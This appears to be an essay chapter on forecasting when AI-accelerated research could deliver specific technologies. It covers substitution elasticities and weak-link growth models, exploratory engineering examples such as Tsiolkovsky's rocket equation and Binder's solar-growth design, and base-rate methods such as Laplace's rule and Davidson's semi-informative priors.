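The forecast describes a scenario in which everything people would otherwise develop by 2125 arrives within ten years. It allows for uneven progress, but the equation can't show which technologies would be late. Suppose a forecaster expects a room-temperature superconductor around 2080 at the present rate of research. Even if productivity grew ten times as fast, the forecaster shouldn't divide the wait by ten, because the date depends on how quickly people can make and measure compounds, and on whether a suitable one exists. A technology that needs only better software could arrive much sooner than the average suggests.

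### Weak links

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally to research, and one unit of each together produces one unit of progress. The table shows what happens if thinking increases but experiments do not.

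| Units of thinking | Inputs replace each other perfectly | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

If thinking and experiments can replace each other perfectly, progress is the ordinary average of the two. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, it is the square root of their product. With an elasticity of ½, it is 2 / (1/thinking + 1/experiments), so progress always stays below twice the scarcer input, however much there is of the other. Amdahl's law has the same form.

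MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, C^0.7 × P^0.3, has an elasticity of 1, the lowest value at which thinking alone can raise progress without limit. If the elasticity were ½ and the 70 percent weight stayed the same, unlimited thinking would make research effort at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as large, and technology would at first advance about 2.5 times as fast. A decade would then bring about 18 years of progress instead of 171. If the number of laboratories also grew 16-fold, the decade would bring about 40 years.

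The most direct evidence on the elasticity in research comes from a 2019 study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below 1 in every field and about ½ in the median field. But the study compared combinations of people, not of people and machines. Jones also points out that a computer can solve in a minute a statistical problem that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as dramatically.

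In his model, the share of research tasks that AI can take over matters more than how well it does them. He considers machines that become infinitely good at their tasks, assuming they initially account for a third of research spending and the elasticity is ½.

| Share of current human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up in progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
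| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up thus requires machines to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks. These figures rest on the generous assumption that microscopes, telescopes and other existing machines also become infinitely good. If machines become infinitely good at only half of the tasks they already do, and people keep all of theirs, progress speeds up by just 44 percent. Like Duraisamy, Jones therefore expects much larger gains in pure mathematics than in fields that rely heavily on experiments.

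Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had applied the same reasoning to the whole economy in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019). They divided the production of both goods and ideas into tasks, some of which machines can do. As machines improve, the tasks they cannot do become the main constraint, and growth can stay moderate even when machines do most of the work. But if machines take over every task, growth can accelerate without limit.

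Jones and Tonetti use American data to estimate how quickly this might happen. They call the remaining tasks weak links because every task is essential and the weakest one limits total output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which is lower than most estimates for labour and capital as a whole. At that elasticity, if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18 or 19 percent. It would rise by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and more than triple with an elasticity of 0.75.

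Their forecasts also include machines helping to produce ideas, which lead to more automation and then more ideas. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 would be only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10 percent a year by 2040. Incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

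Jones and Tonetti warn that these figures, from a March 2026 draft, may change. The figures depend heavily on the share of tasks that machines had taken over at each date, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT. If the estimated rate of automation is halved, the minimum amount by which machines must improve faster than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, quotes a figure of 13 percent for growth by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but argues for at least 30 percent on the grounds that automation will come sooner than they assume.

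The disagreement is therefore partly about how long the weak links will last. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors that help one another, with economic growth paying for more research. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and just 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, but their result doesn't show whether machines could take over laboratory work that quickly.

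The elasticity may also rise with time. A biologist with one microscope who suddenly gets a thousand brilliant assistants has little use for most of them this month, but over several years they might invent methods that need the microscope less. Jones and Tonetti allow for something similar in production, where labour and capital replace each other more easily once people can automate more tasks. The weak-link models are therefore more reliable for the first few years after a surge in thinking than for the whole decade.

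Weak links also allow a large one-off gain, like the jump in the search model. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, notes that growth could be explosive during such a jump, and most of the jump might happen within a single decade.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar forecast for biology and medicine in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guessed that they could bring 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years.

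Amodei, unlike MacAskill and Moorhouse, bases his estimate on discoveries. He thinks that much of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one major advance a year, usually a broadly useful tool or method, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make many of these advances, and some could have come much earlier, so he expects that far more talent would increase their rate at least tenfold. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year, because animal experiments and designing new equipment take time.

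CRISPR is Amodei's best example. Biologists noticed the unusual repeated DNA behind it in bacteria in 1987, but researchers didn't show how to turn the system into a general tool for cutting DNA until 2012. More intelligence might have saved many of those 25 years, but not all. In 2005 several groups recognized that the sequences between the repeats matched viral DNA, which they could do only because other scientists had sequenced enough viruses. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria from infection. His argument also relies on successful discoveries chosen in hindsight.

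In Benjamin Jones's model, even unlimited numbers of AI geniuses would not make biology advance ten times as fast if people still had to do half of their present research tasks. Much of biology may be in that position until robots can do most laboratory work. Amodei expects AI to find ways around such limits over time, so in effect he expects the elasticity to rise.

### Signs of a speed-up by 2026

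Outside software, the clearest acceleration by October 2026 was in mathematics, where AI systems had produced hundreds of new results in a few months. "Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus" (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for the natural sciences, covering about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier.

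This doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools and would probably have published more anyway. The number of papers is also a poor measure of progress, particularly if AI makes papers easier to write. Many of the papers in the study used earlier kinds of machine learning, so the study is weak evidence of what the newest systems can do.

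New products do not yet offer much of a test either. Mansfield found an average lag of seven years between academic research and products. If that lag still holds, most of the benefit of AI-assisted research from 2025 and 2026 would appear in the 2030s. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast also begins only at parity, so slow progress in laboratories today would not refute it.

In the *Nature* study, scientists who used AI individually published more, but the range of topics they collectively studied was almost 5 percent narrower. Hao, Xu and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data. If that continues, AI could speed up work on known problems while doing less for subjects where nobody has yet made the necessary measurements.

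## How to allow for undiscovered science in a forecast

A forecaster can't use a growth equation to predict when a particular technology will arrive. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI, recommends studying one technology at a time. It was responding to claims like that of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology, or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once AI did all AI research, but it thinks people have hardly studied how hard technologies like these are to build.

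*Does Fundamental Science Limit Technological Progress?* proposes a forecast in three steps. The forecaster first chooses a technology and defines it concretely. The second step is to state what AI is available, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The forecaster then estimates how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. Other researchers can change the assumptions and see how the estimate changes.

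One objection is that nobody can predict what an AI far cleverer than people would do. Epoch AI replies that a forecaster can start with a billion AI workers that merely match the best human experts. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, more capable AIs could too. If they couldn't, the calculation would at least show what more capable AIs would have to do better. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a good estimate of the experiments involved, which is the hardest part.

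### Designs that came before the technology

Epoch AI considers exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to show that a device could work, the closest existing work to what it wants.

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1903), in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, worked out that a rocket could reach space. A rocket gains speed by throwing gas backwards, and the speed it can gain is

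Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust gas, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. ESA's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky* credits him with the figure of about 8 kilometres per second for reaching orbit. He calculated that burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen could give an exhaust speed of 5.7 kilometres per second. A rocket using that fuel would have to weigh about four times as much full as empty. Gunpowder gases leave at roughly 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh nearly 3,000 times as much full as empty, which nobody could build.

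Tsiolkovsky assumed too high an exhaust speed, but his conclusion held because the margin was large. Real hydrogen engines reach only about 4.5 kilometres per second, and gravity and air resistance also slow the rocket as it climbs. Correcting for the lower exhaust speed and these losses gives a ratio of about eight, which engineers can achieve by dropping empty stages on the way up.

The design needed no undiscovered phenomenon. James Dewar had liquefied hydrogen in 1898, the year Tsiolkovsky wrote the article. But engineers had to learn to pump very cold liquids, cool the engine and steer the rocket. A rocket first reached space in 1944, burning alcohol instead of hydrogen, and the first satellite followed in 1957. Nobody could have predicted these dates from Tsiolkovsky's equation. His article did little to speed up the work, because hardly anyone outside Russia read it.

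In 1945 the British writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed using satellites to relay radio and telephone signals. A satellite that circles the Earth once a day above the equator stays over the same spot. Its distance r from the Earth's centre follows from

r³ = GMT²/4π²,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and T is the length of a day. This puts the satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the ground, where three of them, evenly spaced, can reach almost everywhere except the areas around the poles. The first satellite in such an orbit went up in 1964. Clarke was right about the orbit but expected the relays to be space stations with crews, partly because the electronics of 1945 used valves that somebody had to replace. The transistor, which came two years later, made his idea much easier to carry out. A forecast based only on known science can therefore be too pessimistic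 as well as too optimistic.

Epoch AI admits that it chose these two successes to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if anyone could see all the failures. Some proposals have failed. In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would scoop up hydrogen from space and burn it in a fusion engine. Later calculations suggested that the drag on the scoop would probably exceed the engine's thrust. Nobody has a full list of such proposals, so nobody knows what share of them were right. Even with a list, it would be hard to judge the designs that nobody has built, since they may be impossible, too expensive or just early. Experts can also be too pessimistic, as Rutherford was in 1933 if he meant that nobody would ever control atomic energy.

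### What a design leaves out

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue from known physics that people could one day send self-copying probes to every galaxy still within reach. They were interested in why nobody has seen signs of aliens, since an older civilization elsewhere could have done the same.

In one design for a space probe, each probe carries a replicator that lands on an asteroid and builds more machines from the rock. A solar-powered gun launches the probe, so the probe needs fuel only to slow down. A probe that carries a 30-gram replicator at 80 percent of the speed of light and brakes with a fusion rocket would have a mass of about 15 tonnes.

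They would power the gun by taking the planet Mercury apart and turning half of it into solar collectors. They would start with one square kilometre of panels on the surface and use a tenth of the power to lift material into space, where it would become collectors within five years. By their figures, each collector supplies enough energy in five years to lift the material for several hundred more. Mercury would be gone in 31 years, and most of it would leave in the last four. Launching two fusion probes towards each of about 760 million galaxies would then take six hours of the Sun's energy.

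The six-hour launch time depends on the weight of the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams partly by analogy with the smallest acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. With a cautious 1980 design that weighs 500 tonnes, they find that the launch takes 11,400 years. Both times are short compared with the age of the universe, so their argument about aliens holds either way. But to judge which time is more realistic, a forecaster would need to know how small a self-copying machine can be, and nobody has the intermediate knowledge to say.

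The design also relies on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task a person can perform. These assumptions cover most of the discoveries and know-how that the project would need. The two acknowledge that it is easy to show that a machine is compatible with physics and much harder to estimate "when, how and if" anyone could build it. Epoch AI describes them as arguing that humanity could start colonizing the universe "within decades". This is misleading, because the 31 years begin when automated mining starts on Mercury, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect the necessary AI and self-copying machines at some point in the next few millennia.

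Epoch AI knows of only one public study that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder (2026) asks how fast the energy supply could grow if robots did all the work. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it, which limits how fast an economy powered by such panels can grow. Today's panels need about a year, mainly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs flimsy panels that last one year, with storage for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. The whole system generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. After he allows for the energy and time needed to build the factories, the system could double in size about every 16 days.

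Binder excludes speculative technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing, so his design probably doesn't depend on any undiscovered phenomenon. But he allows for decades of engineering advances, and he relies on solar cells made with perovskites, crystals that absorb light well but tend to break down in heat and moisture. Nobody yet makes the kind he needs on a large scale. His result describes how fast the system could grow once engineers had perfected it, not how long perfecting it would take. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly complained that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

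### A procedure and an example

To get from a design to a date, a forecaster has to estimate the missing discoveries separately from the engineering:

1. List the steps between today and a working, affordable device.
2. For each step, decide whether people lack a fundamental law, a phenomenon, intermediate knowledge or know-how.
3. Estimate the probability that at least one step needs an unknown discovery.
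4. Estimate the yearly chance of making that discovery with the present amount of research.
5. Estimate how much added intelligence would speed up discovery, and separately how much it would speed up engineering.

To make a power cable that superconducts at room temperature, somebody must find a material that does this at ordinary pressure, make it by the tonne, turn it into flexible wire and show that the wire lasts. The material is a missing phenomenon, and the later steps need intermediate knowledge and know-how, which can take a long time to develop. For example, copper-oxide superconductors are brittle ceramics, and companies took roughly two decades after their discovery to start selling long lengths of good wire.

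The third estimate is often the hardest. If nature already produces the effect, as stars do with fusion and birds do with flight, people don't need a new phenomenon to copy it, though they may lack much other knowledge. An unknown obstacle is also less likely when a design has large margins, as Tsiolkovsky's did, and more likely when attempts repeatedly fail for reasons nobody can explain.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real technology. Suppose that a device needs one discovery, which has a 2 percent yearly rate, and that engineers then take 20 years to develop the device. If r is the yearly rate and engineering takes E years, the chance that the device arrives within H years is

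1 − e^(−r(H − E)).

If engineering becomes ten times faster, it takes two years. The device then arrives within ten years only if somebody makes the discovery in the first eight, which has a 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15 percent, chance of happening. If discovery also becomes ten times faster, the chance is 1 − e^(−1.6), or about 80 percent. The last column of the table assumes a 50 percent chance that the device needs no discovery.

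| What becomes ten times faster | Median wait, discovery needed | Arrival within ten years, discovery needed | Arrival within ten years, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 years | 0% | 0% |
| Discovery only | 23 years | 0% | 0% |
| Engineering only | 37 years | 15% | 57% |
| Both | 5 years | 80% | 90% |

Two forecasters who agree about engineering could therefore give probabilities as far apart as 15 and 90 percent. Speeding up discovery alone shortens the median wait more than speeding up engineering alone, but it would not produce the technology within ten years, because the engineering would still take 20 years.

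Making discovery ten times faster may take far more than ten times as much intelligence. If the elasticity of discovery speed with respect to intelligence is 0.2, it would take 100,000 times as much. Even a thousandfold increase in intelligence would raise the 15 percent only to about 47 percent.

The discovery may also not exist. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the device needs no discovery, a 40 percent chance that it needs one that exists, and a 10 percent chance that the device is impossible. The last two figures in the table's right-hand column then fall from 57 and 90 percent to 56 and 82 percent. Failed searches should raise the probability that a device is impossible. If that probability starts at 20 percent, and a possible device has a 2 percent chance each year of its discovery being made, fifty years without success should raise the 20 percent to about 40 percent.

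### Laplace's rule

The simplest source for the yearly rate is the length of the search so far. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is how often it has risen before. He assumed that every possible daily chance, from 0 to 1, was equally likely to begin with. After S successes in T trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

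(S + 1)/(T + 2).

After 48 years of failed search, for example, this gives 1/50, or 2 percent, for the next year.

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show that the probability Laplace's rule gives depends on how the forecaster divides up time. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years, and two seismologists estimate the chance of one in the next ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 33 percent. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 48 percent. As the trials get shorter, the estimate approaches 50 percent.

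They recommend using that limit, so that everyone gets the same answer. After T years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next t years is

t/(T + t).

After fifty years of failure, the formula gives a chance of 8/58, or 14 percent, of success in the next eight years, close to the 15 percent in the example. If discovery becomes ten times faster, those eight years contain eighty years' worth of searching, and the chance rises to 80/130, or 62 percent, compared with 80 percent in the example. The formula gives a lower chance because the example treated the rate of 2 percent as known. After a long failed search, the true rate may be much lower, and ten times a tiny rate is still small.

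Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is too optimistic about hard problems that people have just begun to work on. If a laboratory had spent one year looking for a way to cancel gravity, the rule would give it a 50 percent chance of succeeding in the next year. The rule also ignores everything researchers have learned, and it counts a year with three researchers the same as a year with three thousand.

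### Semi-informative priors

In his 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson tries to correct the overly optimistic forecasts that Laplace's rule produces. He wanted a starting estimate for when AI would do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. If applied from 1956, when AI research began as a field, the rule implies implausibly high chances of success: 50 percent in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten.

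Davidson therefore replaces the 50 percent with a lower chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version of his method, the expected chance after n years of failure is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next t years is

t/(N + n + t − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. To choose a better N, he compares AI with other goals. He lists eleven scientific and technological efforts that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. He also uses data from the research group AI Impacts on notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians settle about one in 170 of these each year. He favours a chance of success in the first year between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. Counting from the end of 2019, Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of such an AI by 2036, while his central figure gives 4 percent.

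A forecaster can apply the same formula to a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The table gives the chance that somebody finds one between 2026 and 2036. The forecaster might count years of failure from 1911, when physicists discovered superconductivity, or from 1987, when a copper oxide first made much higher temperatures seem realistic.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1911 | Counting from 1987 |
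|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 8% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 6% | 10% |
| 1/300 | 2% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 1% |

The starting date matters a good deal under Laplace's rule but hardly at all if the first-year chance is low. Davidson found the same for AI. The forecast depends mostly on a judgement about how hard the problem was before anyone had tried it, and the evidence for that judgement is thin. Davidson calls his own arguments for it fairly weak and acknowledges that a list of successful efforts leaves out the failures. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report, argued that a "first trial" has no sensible probability.

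The method also leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to succeeding, which is often the best evidence available. Davidson did this deliberately and meant the result as a starting point for people to revise. Anyone forecasting AI in 2026 also has to consider what the systems of the past five years can do. Similarly, the Ottawa experiments on placing carbon atoms are better evidence about molecular manufacturing than the number of years since Drexler proposed it.

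Davidson's method can help a forecaster judge the effect of added intelligence, because a trial need not be a year. In another version, he counts each fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far as one trial. Research was growing quickly, so this version has more trials before 2036, which raises his central estimate from 4 percent to 8 percent. Counting increases in computing power raises it to 15 percent. These versions assume that the chance of success depends on research effort or computing power, and a forecaster can't use the formula to find out whether that is true of a discovery in chemistry.

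### Surveys and sudden jumps

Experts know which experiments nearly worked, so their opinions can supply some of what these formulas leave out. But their record of predicting dates is mixed. In a 1964 RAND Corporation survey by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, the middle estimate for controlled fusion power fell in the mid-1980s. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The forecast did not reach 50% for the automation of every occupation, a nearly equivalent outcome, until 2116. People who choose to work on a problem may also be unusually optimistic about it. Surveys are probably more useful for learning what experts think is missing than for predicting when it will be found.

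Another approach is to count how often technology has jumped ahead of its trend. By 2020, AI Impacts had studied 37 technological trends and found ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of where earlier progress would have taken it. Two of these, nuclear weapons and the yttrium compound that superconducted at 93 K in 1987, each came soon after a basic discovery. But others, such as the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, were mostly much larger versions of things engineers already knew how to build.

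The study shows that large jumps happen, but it doesn't measure how often discoveries happen. The researchers picked many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump in them, so the sample contains too many jumps. Some discoveries also never show up as a jump. For example, germ theory changed medicine greatly, but death rates from most infections fell over decades.

### Steps that nobody listed

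The worked example assumed that the forecaster had listed every step, and a missing step can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the device needs two discoveries instead of one, made one after the other, each with the same 2 percent yearly rate. If only engineering becomes ten times faster, the second discovery lowers the chance of arrival within ten years from 15 percent to about 1 percent. If discovery becomes ten times faster too, it lowers the chance from 80 percent to about 48 percent. Even with only one discovery, an unlisted three-year durability test that nobody can shorten would lower that 80 percent to 63 percent. But a list that describes only one route can make a technology look harder than it is. A second, independent and equally promising way to make the missing discovery would double the yearly rate.

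Roadmaps can reveal some of the missing steps. Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up teams to build scientific tools, has published one called the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*. It covers 20 scientific fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with researchers and others. For each research gap, it lists things that might fill it and the groups already working on them.

Many of the entries are for tools or data that don't exist yet. One is for a shared record of how people make materials, including failed experiments. Sun and David lacked such a record when they tried to learn from published recipes. Another is for measured properties of millions of material samples, which are needed because existing databases rely heavily on simulation. Someone forecasting computer-designed materials might easily have listed "find the material" and "make the material" but left out the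 shared record and the measurements.

*Launching Convergent's Substack* (2025) claims that science is held back by missing tools, datasets and platforms rather than a lack of talent. Convergent Research's map alone can't establish this, because it lists what researchers say they want, and the organization describes it as neither complete nor in order of importance. Convergent also raises money to build such tools. It looks for problems that a team could solve, so a gap that no known project could fill, like the missing element in Szilard's patent, would be unlikely to appear on the map.

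*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there may be 100 to 200 missing capabilities of the kind focused research organizations could supply. A typical team has 10 to 30 people, runs for three to seven years and costs $20 million to $50 million. Filling all the gaps would therefore cost between $2 billion and $10 billion, which is modest compared with the $40 billion or more that the NIH spends each year. If the estimate is roughly right, a good deal of intermediate knowledge is missing more for lack of money and organization than for lack of new ideas.

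But the benefits are hard to foresee. Marblestone and colleagues point out that the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a cent in about two decades, and that this made possible many kinds of research the developers of sequencing had not expected. Early on, Convergent Research also judged Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, worth supporting. Lean later became important for AI systems that do mathematics.

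They have also learned that it is hard to list steps in advance. They first set their teams fixed numerical goals years ahead, as some government agencies do, but these often turned out to be the wrong ones. The teams now keep a fixed long-term aim and revise their near-term plans several times a year. A forecaster should revise just as often. In the example with fifty years of failed search, the device had a 62 percent chance of arriving within ten years, assuming faster discovery and engineering. If three of those years passed without the discovery, the chance of meeting the original deadline would fall to about 38 percent.
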